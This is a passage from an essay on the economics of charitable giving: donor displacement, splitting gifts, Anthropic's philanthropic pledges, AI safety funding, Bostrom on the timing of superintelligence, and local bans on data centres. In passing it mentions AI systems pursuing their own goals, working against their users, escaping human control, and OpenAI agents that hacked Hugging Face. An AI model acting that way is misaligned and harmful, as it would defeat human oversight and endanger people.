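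Ostrom's groups had advantages that disappear as groups grow. Their members knew one another, expected to meet again and could see who was cheating. Suppose a new vaccine would cost $500 million to develop and be worth $10,000 to each of 100,000 poor villages. Its total value would be $1 billion, twice the cost, but each village would gain only a tiny fraction of the cost, and 100,000 villages can't watch one another or hold a meeting. The villages' low incomes make this worse, because $10,000 may be all each could pay for something that saves its children's lives. Dangerous AI systems could likewise harm people far beyond the place that pays to make them safe. In such cases a national government, an international fund or a rich impartial donor may have to pay, since they can count the benefit to everyone.

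A distant funder still has to find out what the project is worth in each place, because its value may vary. If the plant on the river smells, six towns might gain $200,000 each while the four nearest lose $100,000 each. The total value would then be $800,000, less than the plant costs. A donor who multiplied the first town's estimate by ten would build it anyway, although people in the four nearest towns could have warned her against it.

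## How donors divide their giving in practice

Giving to bed nets reduces what a donor gives to the library only if she has already decided how much to give in total. Some donors have, such as those who give exactly 10 percent of their income every year, and they must take any gift to the library out of what they would have given elsewhere. But most people set no such budget, and they may spend the money they don't give to a food pantry on restaurant meals rather than bed nets.

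### Whether one cause takes money from another

Surveys are an unreliable guide to how donors divide their giving. In one survey, nearly 80 percent of American households said that giving after disasters had not affected their other gifts, but people may be reluctant to admit cutting back. Deryugina and Marx (2020), in *Is the Supply of Charitable Donations Fixed?*, used tax records instead. A tornado suddenly creates a need in a place nobody could predict, so it works rather like an experiment on donors who live in the same state but outside its path.

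One study examined the 327 tornadoes that killed at least one person in the United States between 2002 and 2017, and donations from about 27,000 ZIP codes. For each death, households more than 20 miles away in the same state gave about $2.2 million more in total. The deaths stand in for the overall damage, since the average fatal tornado also destroys more than $50 million of property. If people had only moved money from one charity to another, total giving would not have risen. The estimate is imprecise, and the true figure could plausibly be below $100,000 or above $4 million.

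Charities in the donors' own areas did not seem to lose money. Their receipts rose slightly, though by too little to distinguish from no change. In an earlier version of the study, Deryugina and Marx ruled out a loss to these charities of more than 16 cents for each extra dollar people gave.

The tax records cover only the 30 percent or so of households that itemise their deductions. These households tend to be richer, but they make about 84 percent of individual donations. Churches do not have to file the returns that show what charities receive, so this test would miss a fall in donations to them, and religion receives more American donations than any other cause. Tornadoes in other states had no clear effect on giving, so the extra generosity was itself fairly local and may not tell us much about gifts to Nigeria.

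An earlier version of Scharf, Smith and Ottoni-Wilhelm's (2022) study of major fundraising appeals followed British donors for twenty weeks around each of six appeals for disasters abroad. Donations to the appeals rose and did not fall below normal afterwards. Donations to other charities also rose at first, then dipped by a similar amount, because people had made some of their usual gifts early. A hospice that looked only at its income during the dip might wrongly conclude that the appeal had reduced its donations overall.

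Political campaigns may lose donations when people give to disaster relief. In *Are Political and Charitable Giving Substitutes?*, Yildirim, Simonov and colleagues found that in the six weeks after disasters abroad, donations to the American Red Cross rose by 34.9 percent while political donations fell by 18.8 percent. These are percentages of different totals, so they don't show how many dollars moved from one to the other. Six weeks is also too short to tell whether donors stopped giving to campaigns or just gave later.

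Laboratory experiments often find that when people have a chance to give to one charity, they give less to others. A 2019 review that Deryugina and Marx quote calls the evidence "decidedly mixed" on whether people have a fixed budget for altruism.

GiveWell estimates that about half of the money it influenced would otherwise have gone to other charities, which suggests more competition for donations than the disaster studies do. The figure is rough because nobody can observe what those donors would have done. But it is plausible, because charities ask for one extra gift after a disaster, whereas GiveWell tries to change where people give every year.

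### Why small losses can matter

Suppose a dollar does R times as much good in a programme abroad as at a local charity, and each dollar given locally reduces gifts to the programme by d dollars. If a dollar at the local charity does 1 unit of good, the total effect of giving it there is

1 − dR

A local gift does good overall only if d, the share of it that would otherwise have gone to a more effective programme, is less than 1/R, where R is how many times as much good that programme does per dollar. A programme at GiveWell's current minimum for cost-effectiveness does roughly 35 times as much good per dollar as handing out cash in Ohio. If the local gift is only as good as cash, it must take less than about 3 cents per dollar from the programme. If it is ten times as good as cash, R falls to 3.5 and the limit rises to about 29 cents.

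Displacement in the other direction matters much less. Even if every dollar sent abroad took a dollar from the local charity, the gain would be R − 1, or 34 units in the first case and 2.5 in the second. The local charity's staff could still reasonably object to the loss.

When people who would never have given abroad donate locally, they take nothing away from charities abroad. A useful gift to a food pantry does more good than spending the money on another dinner out. Most American donors are probably in this position, since so little American giving goes abroad. An effective altruist who criticises a friend for supporting the pantry may only persuade the friend to give less. The criticism makes more sense between two people who have each set aside a tenth of their income and are deciding where to send it.

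### Splitting a gift

Telling donors about more effective charities changes their choices less than one might expect. *Effective Altruism and the Human Mind* (Schubert and Caviola, 2024) describes a survey in which Jonathan Berman and colleagues asked people how they make various decisions. Most said they would choose a restaurant by personal taste but an investment by objective measures of quality. People tend to treat charity as a matter of taste, and most prefer a cause that means something to them even after learning that another does more good.

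Donors who prefer a local cause may still be willing to give part of their money to a more effective one. Persuading someone to double her donations is hard and only doubles the good they do. Experts in surveys that Schubert and Caviola cite estimate that the most effective charities do at least 100 times as much good as the average one. Moving even a tenth of a gift from an average charity to one of the most effective could therefore do far more good than doubling it.

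In *Boosting the impact of charitable giving with donation bundling and micromatching* (2023), the psychologists Lucius Caviola and Joshua Greene asked people to choose between their favourite charity and one that experts considered highly effective, and let some of them split the money between the two. The option to split raised donations to the effective charities by 76 percent. Offering matching funds, at a higher rate for those who gave the effective charity a larger share, raised these donations by another 55 percent.

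Caviola and Greene then built a website, Giving Multiplier, where donors name a favourite charity, pick an effective one from a list and divide their gift between the two. Other donors supply matching funds. The site raised more than $1.5 million in its first 14 months.

If a programme abroad does 35 times as much good as a donor's favourite charity, $100 does 100 units of good at the favourite, 3,500 abroad and 1,800 if split evenly. Moving half the gift abroad therefore does about half as much good as moving all of it, and the donor may be much more willing to move half. Some people who would have given everything to the effective charity also split their gifts, but the 76 percent rise shows that others more than made up for them.

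Much of this money would otherwise have gone to the donor's favourite charity. If the donor was going to give the library $100 anyway, an even split leaves it with $50 less before any match. The people who supply the matching money probably favour effective charities already. If they would otherwise have given the same money to those charities, the $1.5 million overstates what the site achieved.

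### What other people think of impartial donors

Donors can lose some goodwill in their own communities by giving to strangers. In *Biased Benevolence* (2022), Kyle Law, Dylan Campbell and Brendan Gaesser asked people to judge someone who helped strangers when the same resources could have helped someone socially closer. People found this less morally acceptable than helping the closer person, even when it did more good. They also expected the helper to have worse relationships and cooperated less with that person. The result held when both groups were equally far away, so physical distance did not explain it.

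People seem to disapprove of the helper for letting someone down. *What We Owe to Family* (2020), by the psychologists Ryan McManus, Max Kleiman-Weiner and Liane Young, found that people thought better of someone who helped a stranger than of someone who helped a relative, as long as the helper didn't have to choose between them. When the helper did have to choose, people thought worse of the one who picked the stranger. But they reversed this judgment when the helper's role required impartiality.

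Political leaders may have such a role. In a 2021 study of the coronavirus pandemic, Jim Everett and colleagues asked nearly 24,000 people in 22 countries about leaders who faced moral dilemmas. People put more trust in leaders who wanted to help everyone equally than in those who favoured their own citizens.

People probably won't avoid a woman who donates bed nets with money she would have spent on clothes, but they may well avoid her if she does it instead of paying for her mother's care. Splitting a gift could let a donor protect her reputation and still support her favourite charity. It is less clear whether people judge a billionaire as they would judge a relative, a neighbour or a public official.

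Some donors have also drawn criticism for comparing lives openly. In a 2010 guest post for GiveWell, Dario Amodei, now chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that an adult's death was "perhaps 2 or 3 times worse than an infant's death". Olson (2026) reports in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* that Taylor Budowich, a former White House official, publicised the remark and wrote of the "insane beliefs" of people at Anthropic. The comparison was unremarkable among effective altruists, and GiveWell's staff still valued an adult's life above a child's in early 2019.

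### The money expected from Anthropic

Amodei and his six co-founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their shares in Anthropic, which has close ties to effective altruism. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) sets out what the company, its founders and its staff have promised. Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, at $83 each. The amounts below use that price, and those for staff gifts and matches are based on estimates by the news site TechCrunch.

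| Promise | Value at $83 a share | Progress by late November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Founders' pledge of 80% of their shares | $112 billion | Not binding, with no dates or recipients |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | Shares now in a company subsidiary, with no timetable for grants |
| Company match on shares that staff pledge | $46 billion | Depends on the staff pledges |
| Shares that staff have pledged | $20 billion | Most staff cannot yet sell or give the bulk of their shares |
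| Grants to Bay Area nonprofits | $0.05 billion | First $500,000 granted |

The promises add up to about $248 billion, equal to two fifths of what Americans gave to charity in 2025. Very little of the promised money is known to have reached a working charity. The total changes with the share price, which opened at $111.50 on the first day of trading and closed at $87.64 two sessions later. The founders' pledge covers about 1.35 billion shares, so each $10 change in the price changes the pledge's value by about $13.5 billion.

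The founders' pledges are the largest of these promises and the easiest to break. In its filing for the share sale, Anthropic calls them "voluntary, revocable expressions" of what the founders intend. The founders could give to charities directly or put the shares into a foundation or a donor-advised fund, an account from which a donor recommends grants later. Donor-advised funds have no minimum yearly payout, so money can stay in one for years after the donor has officially given it away. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the Associated Press that few technology executives had "actually managed to empty the safe", according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026).

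Anthropic's founders have less reason than most to hold on to their shares, because they could fulfill their 80 percent giving pledge without giving up their joint voting power. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, reports that the founders together hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters put to shareholders, and that a founder who keeps just 2 percent of a personal stake still helps decide how the group votes.

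The company's fund is further along than the pledge, since Anthropic has already put 846.8 million shares, or 5 percent of the total, into a subsidiary it owns outright. The shares aren't yet a gift to anyone, because Anthropic's own board will decide what the fund pays out until it approves a governance structure, according to the filing quoted in Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026). The board may add up to 2 percent more each time the share price rises by half and stays there for most of 120 trading days. The company has ruled out using the fund's Anthropic shares for lobbying or political donations (Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026)).

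Anthropic's staff may give sooner than its founders. About half of staff take part in a programme in which the company adds three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving employees and one for each pledged by newer employees. Matching cost the company $541 million in 2025, but that figure does not show how much had reached charities. Most shareholders face selling restrictions for up to 180 days, though these could end earlier, after the company reports its results for the first quarter of 2027. The founders may have to wait a full year to sell some of their shares.

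Nonprofits near Anthropic's headquarters have been the first to benefit visibly. On 10 November the San Francisco Foundation (2026) announced a $50 million commitment from the company for Bay Area nonprofits through 2027. The first grants went to a food bank, the charity GLIDE, a winter shelter and a toy programme run by firefighters. Local groups hope for much more, but Focal News' *Anthropic's Seven Cofounders Pledge 80% of Equity* (2026) reports that the founders have not said where their money will go.

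The $50 million is about one dollar in every 5,000 that Anthropic, its founders and its staff have promised. If spent on programmes like those GiveWell funds, it might save between 4,500 lives, at a cost of $11,000 each, and 11,600 lives, at $4,300 each. But that comparison matters only if the money would otherwise have gone to such programmes. A company spokesperson said that it did not come from the Public Benefit Fund. Anthropic might otherwise have spent it on computers, in which case funding the food bank did not take money away from people in Nigeria.

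Anthropic's other named commitments also deal largely with problems in rich countries. It has set aside $200 million to study and address AI's effects on jobs, and $150 million to place early-career workers at nonprofits to help with AI. It has also said the fund might give money directly to "specific populations", without naming any. If those are American workers who lose their jobs to AI, by the income rule each dollar would do roughly a twentieth as much good as it would for poor families in Kenya, though the company may still feel it owes those workers something.

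Peter Singer would like the new donors to give further from home. He called their wealth a "once-in-a-lifetime kind of opportunity" to reduce extreme poverty. Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz were early investors in Anthropic, and according to AsiaOne they moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025. Their foundation made a larger commitment to GiveWell's recommendations in 2026, mainly because it expected volatile assets to grow. Anthropic's rise may therefore already be bringing money to malaria programmes, before its founders have given away any of their pledged shares.

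Spending the whole pledge this way would be harder. Spread over twenty years, $112 billion would provide $5.6 billion a year, more than the world now spends on malaria in Africa. The cost of saving another life would probably climb well above $11,000 long before the money ran out. Cash transfers could absorb far more, since $112 billion would give 112 million people $1,000 each, minus delivery costs. Kumar Garg, whose nonprofit Renaissance Philanthropy matches donors with scientific projects, warned that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard", and nonprofits are not counting on large donations soon.

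## AI safety as a benefit no single community will pay for

Some of the money from Anthropic will probably go to AI safety, which many effective altruists think does even more good per dollar than bed nets. They reached this view by asking the same questions they had asked about malaria: how many people the problem affects, how much others are doing about it, and whether more money would help. Abi Olvera (2026) writes in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions* that AI safety "started with the same math".

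Andy Masley, a blogger and effective altruist, argues that engineers can probably build machines that match human intelligence, perhaps in his lifetime, because evolution produced it without any magic ingredient. Intelligence let people reshape the planet, so he thinks a sudden and enormous increase in it could change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. People might use such machines as weapons or to make a dictatorship permanent. The machines might also pursue goals of their own and kill anyone in the way. Masley doesn't know how likely any of this is. He met a lot of scorn when he began to worry about it in 2016, but an extra dollar can be well spent on a problem that few people take seriously.

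### What a one-in-a-million cut in the risk is worth

Suppose that $10 million of research cuts the chance of a catastrophe that would kill all 8 billion people by one in a million:

8,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 8,000

The research then averts 8,000 expected deaths (the number of deaths multiplied by the fall in their probability) at $1,250 each, compared with about $4,300 for nets in Nigeria. But these averted deaths are spread across the whole world, and a city of one million people accounts for only one of them.

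| Who pays, counting only its own people | Population | Expected deaths averted | Cost of each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A city | 1 million | 1 | $10 million |
| The United States | 340 million | 340 | $29,400 |
| The world | 8 billion | 8,000 | $1,250 |

The American government values a life at about $9 million. At that value, the city should refuse to pay, like any one of the ten towns on the polluted river, but the United States should pay, because 340 lives would be worth about $3 billion to it. Americans who believe the one-in-a-million figure therefore have reason to want their government to fund this research, even if they don't care about foreigners.

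That figure is an assumption chosen here to keep the arithmetic simple, and critics dispute it. If $10 million cuts the chance by only one in ten million, each expected death averted costs $12,500, slightly more than in a programme that just meets GiveWell's current minimum. At one in a hundred million, it costs $125,000. The research matches nets in Nigeria on cost per death averted only if $10 million cuts the chance by at least one in 3.4 million. The research could also do harm, by speeding up dangerous AI.

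No experiment can settle which of these is right. Researchers can compare villages with and without nets, but there is only one world, and if the catastrophe never comes, nobody will know whether the research prevented it. Surveys allow a rough check. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) cites a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher put the chance that human-level AI leads to something like human extinction at 5 percent. At the assumed rate, $1 billion of research would lower that chance to 4.99 percent. The reduction sounds modest, but that is not evidence that the assumed rate is right. A donor who gives nothing to AI safety is also guessing, because her choice makes sense only if the true effect is very small or harmful.

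### How Coefficient Giving divides its money

In Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026), Jacob Davis argues that AI safety has come to dominate the movement. Using an outside database, he counts roughly $840 million in grants from Coefficient Giving in 2025, with nearly $490 million going to long-term and existential risks and about $150 million to global health and development.

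Coefficient Giving's own figures show a smaller imbalance. Berger's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that it directed over $1 billion in 2025, including more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving's *Cool Things Our Global Health & Wellbeing Grantees Accomplished in 2025* (2026) reports that over $400 million was for helping people and farm animals. Davis's figure of $150 million excludes funding for farm animals and probably some other work on present problems.

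He is right about the direction, however. The totals below come from Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026).

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI safety, security and building the field | $168 million | $351 million | On track for over $1 billion |
| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | Over $150 million so far |

Spending on AI safety has grown about sixfold in two years, and Coefficient Giving committed as much in August 2026 as in the whole of 2025. It says it is hurrying mainly because AI might transform the world within a few years, and because new donors may soon arrive with money that organisations need time to learn to use.

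Giving to global health has grown quickly too. Good Ventures committed $1 billion to GiveWell's recommendations for 2026, about as much as Coefficient Giving expects to spend on AI safety that year. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million for a new research organisation called Resolution, is smaller than the $276 million grant for nets in the Congo that it funded jointly with GiveWell. Anyone who took the $1,250 estimate literally would move the money for nets to AI safety. Coefficient Giving funds both, which makes sense if it doubts that a single number can compare them, or if it expects each extra dollar to do less good as either budget grows.

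### Whether the movement is funding itself

Davis mainly objects that the money circulates among members. He says AI safety grants pay for conferences, think tanks and fellowships that support a small, privileged community, while nobody has a reliable plan for making AI safe. Some of the research, such as work on training models with human feedback, has made AI more capable without making it safe. He also doubts that AI safety is neglected, since investors value Anthropic, which he calls a safety organisation, at around $1.5 trillion.

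The last point rests on a confusion between money for AI and money for safety. Investors buy Anthropic's shares because they expect AI to be profitable. Companies pay for some safety research, but they have less reason to pay for work that mostly protects people who will never be their customers. The point about capabilities is more serious, because even sincere researchers could do harm if their work brings dangerous AI closer.

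Whether paying members of the movement is self-dealing depends on whether outsiders benefit from their work, since malaria charities also pay their staff. Redwood Research, which Coefficient Giving's staff recommended for more than $70 million over two years, studies how to control AI systems that may be working against their users. Its chief scientist helped investigate how OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Epoch AI, which was recommended for $68 million over three years, publishes data on AI's progress that anyone can use. Olvera adds that many people now enter the field because they care about AI, whatever they think of effective altruism, and that AI safety is becoming a separate movement.

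Some of the money does go toward making the movement larger. Coefficient Giving has nearly tripled the funds available to groups that promote effective giving and careers. But those groups directed about $300 million to charities in 2025, so grants to them need not benefit only the movement. Some of that $300 million might have reached the same charities anyway.

The charge is strongest on checking results. An outsider can count how many families received a bed net, but the people best able to judge an AI safety project often have grants from the same funder. Coefficient Giving has also sped up its decisions, so that a typical grant needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Twelve days after the first conversation, it approved $10 million for an institute that will encourage mathematicians to work on AI safety. This speed may be justified if AI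 is advancing as fast as Coefficient Giving believes. The funder could still pay critics from outside the movement to review its largest grants afterwards and publish what they find.

### People whom AI harms already

Other critics say that talk of extinction distracts the public from people AI is harming now, such as job applicants rejected by biased programs or women depicted in deepfake pornography. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in three experiments in 2024, with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some read five headlines about AI as a threat to human existence, others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated AI's possible effects.

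The extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment they made people think AI was more capable of causing those too. Participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read.

In the second experiment, however, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that was almost statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The larger third experiment found no such drop, so the result was probably due to chance.

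These experiments measured what people thought just after reading a few headlines. Years of warnings might have a different effect, and so might warnings aimed at legislators, who can pass only so many laws. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, notes that the findings do not settle how the narrative affects funding and regulators' attention. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) accepts that speakers may cause some distraction when they discuss only hypothetical future systems and openly play down present harms.

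Donations to AI safety probably divert money from different people than these critics have in mind. If Coefficient Giving had not spent $351 million on AI safety in 2025, it would more likely have funded malaria or pandemic prevention than campaigns against biased hiring software. Families without mosquito nets therefore have a stronger complaint about its choice than the job applicants rejected by that software.

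### People who want AI's benefits soon

AI safety can also conflict with the interests of people who might live longer if advanced AI arrived sooner. Nick Bostrom is a philosopher whose earlier work did much to persuade effective altruists that AI is dangerous. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares humanity to a heart patient deciding whether to have risky surgery. Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, might kill everyone. But about 170,000 people already die every day, and superintelligence might cure most of what kills them.

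He considers only people alive today and assumes they have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence cured ageing, their risk of dying each year might fall to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. Let x be the chance that launching it kills everybody. Launching at once raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

so they would gain from a launch with any risk below 97 percent. Most of this comes from the 1,400 years. If success added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33 percent.

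It may be better to wait while researchers make AI safer. The table gives some of the waiting times that Bostrom calculates would maximise life expectancy.

| How fast the risk falls each year | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| By 1% of itself | None | None | None | 14 years |
| By 10% | None | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| By 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
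| By 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Waiting is mostly pointless when safety research makes almost no progress, and a short wait is enough when progress is very fast. Bostrom expects the fastest progress just after researchers have the finished system to study, so he favours developing it quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before wide use. He would also base the length of the pause on safety tests.

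The table probably overstates the harm of waiting. It assumes a constant death rate that leaves people 40 more years on average, which means 2.5 percent of them die each year. The actual rate, 170,000 deaths a day, is only about 0.8 percent of the world's population a year, because most people now alive will die decades from now. At that rate, fewer people die during a short delay, and the table's wait of 8 months would become several years.

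People of different ages would still disagree. Suppose success would add 20 years to anyone's life. Someone with 5 years left would gain from an immediate launch at any risk below 80 percent, while someone with 60 years left should refuse any risk above 25 percent. Bostrom argues that the poor and the sick also have more to gain from an early launch, so giving extra weight to the worst-off favours moving faster.

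That last argument assumes that the cures would reach poor people. Bostrom leaves aside how countries would share the benefits. Families in Nigeria who still lack even cheap bed nets have reason to doubt that rejuvenation would reach them soon. They would still face the full risk of extinction, and nobody has asked them whether to take it.

Future generations don't count in this calculation either, although many effective altruists care about AI safety largely for their sake. In a discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says he would not argue that it is correct to leave them out. In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström reads the paper as a case for rushing, which he calls abhorrent in present circumstances.

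The conflict is sharpest between people who want AI soon and people who want a very long pause. Funding safety research can help both. If the risk starts at 50 percent and research makes it fall by 50 percent a year instead of 10, the best length of time to wait drops from nine years to four, and AI is also safer when it arrives. An old person who wants to live to see AI arrive should therefore hope that Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants succeed.

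### What towns voted for in November 2026

On 3 November 2026, voters in dozens of American towns decided whether to restrict data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI. CNBC counted 41 local measures in 10 states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Mahoney's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) reports that 77 percent of all voters rejected data centres and that citizens rather than officials had started more than half of the measures.

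*Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) puts the number of states at 13. Conserve Ohio, a bipartisan campaign, supported measures in ten Ohio cities and villages. All ten passed, several with more than 70 percent of the vote.

Most voters were acting on local concerns, not trying to prevent human extinction. An organiser in northern Florida told Mahoney that people almost always brought up utility bills and data centres when he knocked on their doors. Pollution, water and local control came up elsewhere. A town that keeps a data centre out gets most of the benefit itself, since its residents avoid the noise and fumes whatever the next town does. But it would get only a tiny share of the benefit from any reduction in the risk from AI.

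Developers can also cancel out much of the wider effect by building elsewhere. AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* reports that one project that met resistance in Memphis moved across the state line. Even the local benefit can shrink, because a new data centre may raise electricity bills for every customer in the region, including those in towns that voted no. The institute concludes that the federal government should act.

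Masley cites an estimate by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan that a one-year ban in a single state would delay AI progress by about 5 to 10 hours. The delay would be even shorter if developers built some of the blocked data centres elsewhere. Masley adds that companies train their most advanced models at perhaps a dozen sites, and that he knows of no ban that has stopped any of them. A ban on other data centres mainly makes existing AI slower and more expensive to use.

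### Whether AI safety groups should back the bans

The best reason to back local campaigns is that their supporters know how to organise. PauseAI, which campaigns against the risk of extinction from AI, drew about 300 people to its largest protest, in London in February 2026. Around the same time, a petition in one small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures and stopped a data centre. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes this comparison and also reports a survey of 3,467 British adults in which extinction did least to make people willing to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), a study of 1,063 people, likewise found that concern rises more when messages are about nearer harms such as lost jobs.

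In *Why not take the AI fight to the ground*, a LessWrong commenter says that opponents of data centres are fighting where they have the most power, and that rationalists should join them. Some AI safety advocates already have. Raw Story reports in *Trump's tech allies are losing a fight they didn't see coming* that Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, has allied with a conservative network that organises rallies against data centres.

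Masley thinks the backlash is neutral at best for AI safety and possibly harmful. Politicians who ban data centres may get credit for being tough on AI, and then feel less pressure to regulate AI models. Much of the anger also rests on claims he considers false, especially about water. He fears that if AI safety groups repeat these claims, people who hear them will stop believing the groups about anything else. Masley built his reputation on correcting claims about data centres, so he has an interest in this dispute, but his point about trust would hold whoever made it.

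Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* reports a broader objection from the writer Anton Leicht, who expects a mass movement on AI safety to end up promoting misguided proposals. *Sanders's data center moratorium is risky strategy for AI* advises campaigners to save their political capital for safety standards and to tell legislators how AI could help people make biological weapons.

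A national ban would at least stop developers from moving to the next state. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed one in March 2026. The announcement from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, gives the safety of humanity as the bill's purpose. The bill has made little progress in Congress, according to Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight*. A national ban could push data centres abroad, much as a town's ban pushes them to its neighbours. Masley thinks a national ban might be worthwhile if strict export controls kept other countries from catching up.

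AI safety groups therefore have little to gain from a single town's ban, and would do better to leave the decision to its residents. The votes show that many Americans are willing to restrict the AI industry, which could help a campaign for national rules. Campaigners would first have to persuade those voters that AI models need regulating too, since few opponents of data centres cite AI safety or anything like it.

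### Defences that a town would buy for itself

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, suggested a different role for local action in a 2023 essay. He argued that people should speed up technologies that favor defense over attack, especially those that individuals and small groups can use without a central authority. His examples include cleaner indoor air, secure software and better ways to check information online. He worries about both AI catastrophes and governments or companies that gain enormous power by promising to prevent them.

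Some of these defences solve the problem of the city that won't pay $10 million, because their local benefits alone make them worth buying. Suppose cleaning a school's air costs $20 per pupil a year and spares each family sick days worth $60. The school should do it even if there is never another pandemic. If thousands of schools do the same, even if only for their own families, they will also slow the spread of a virus engineered with AI's help.

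Effective altruists have funded early work on germ-killing ultraviolet lights, which no single school will pay to invent. Olvera hopes the lights will one day mean fewer colds and flus. A global donor can pay for the research and leave towns to buy the lights. This needs much less agreement than a ban on data centres, since a town that buys the lights benefits even if its neighbours don't buy them.

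Local defences work better against people who misuse AI than against an AI that has escaped human control. Clean air could slow a virus, but it would not stop an AI that can find another way to attack. Buterin accepts that defensive technology may not be enough. In a follow-up essay in 2025, he proposed making developers and users of AI liable for the harm it does. As a stronger measure, he suggested a way to cut the world's industrial computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two in an emergency. Large AI chips would stop working unless several international bodies approved their use every week, so even his decentralised plan includes a shutdown mechanism that no town could control.

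## Influence over AI companies and governments as an intermediate goal

A handful of companies, and the governments that could restrain them, make most of the decisions that determine how dangerous AI becomes. Towns and donors make few of them, so people who worry about AI have sought influence over these companies and governments. Influence is an intermediate goal because it does no good until someone uses it to make AI safer. The record so far tests Hoffman's claim that people who feel responsible for the whole world will try to control it, at the expense of everyone else.

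### A seat on OpenAI's board

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $10 million a year for three years to OpenAI, the future maker of ChatGPT, which was then a young nonprofit laboratory. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work together with one other director. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) explains that the money was the less important part. Its reasoning ran roughly as follows:

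1. AI might transform the world within 20 years.
2. If it did, the few laboratories at the forefront would affect the outcome far more than groups that only studied the risks.
3. OpenAI and DeepMind looked like the two most important of these laboratories.
4. A director of one of them could press for safety research, get to know its leading scientists and make the subject more respectable.

Open Philanthropy received no shares. It disclosed that two OpenAI researchers who advised it, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, lived in the same house as Karnofsky, and that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. It planned to judge the grant partly by whether the partnership had changed anything OpenAI did.

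Hoffman (2017) argued in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* that Open Philanthropy's seat on OpenAI's board came at a high price. Some observers thought it was cheap because the grant that secured it was only 3 percent of the $1 billion OpenAI's backers had pledged. Hoffman reasoned that if OpenAI hardly needed the money, it must have wanted something else, and the obvious candidate was Open Philanthropy's approval. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He worried that someone new to the field would see it a year later and assume that the experts considered OpenAI safe. He had already argued in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* that the laboratory was adding to the danger.

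Readers objected that OpenAI already had famous founders and all the talent it wanted, and that Hoffman had offered no evidence that it needed anyone's approval. One pointed out that OpenAI's $1 billion was pledged rather than in hand, so the $30 million grant might matter a good deal. Hoffman answered that this would be worse, because the grant would then be helping a dangerous laboratory grow.

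Evidence from a later lawsuit suggests that the reader was right about the money. Elon Musk, OpenAI's main early funder, put in $38 million in its first years, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*. The grant was nearly as large, but it may have made little difference to whether OpenAI succeeded. Someone who had reviewed messages from the time and talked to Karnofsky wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that OpenAI would have gone ahead without the grant, and would probably just have raised its next round of money before 2019.

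Another participant was less sure, and compared AI research to drawing balls from an urn at $1 million a draw, each with a 1 percent chance of a breakthrough. A laboratory with no other money would then have a 26 percent chance of at least one breakthrough if it received $30 million. If it could already pay for 300 draws, the extra 30 would raise its chance only from 95 to 96 percent. The harm Hoffman feared therefore depends on how easily OpenAI could have found the money elsewhere. Musk and the other founders had promised much more than they had yet paid.

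### The five days in November 2023

Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021, and Helen Toner, who had once worked at Open Philanthropy, joined it the same year. Gizmodo's *The Old OpenAI Board* reports that Tasha McCauley, already a director, also had ties to effective altruism. In November 2023, Toner, McCauley, the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and one other director fired OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

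Toner later said that Altman had an innocent-sounding explanation for every concern, but that the four eventually "just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us" (Fortune, 2024). She said the board learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter. The conflict came to a head after she co-wrote a paper that treated Anthropic more favourably than OpenAI.

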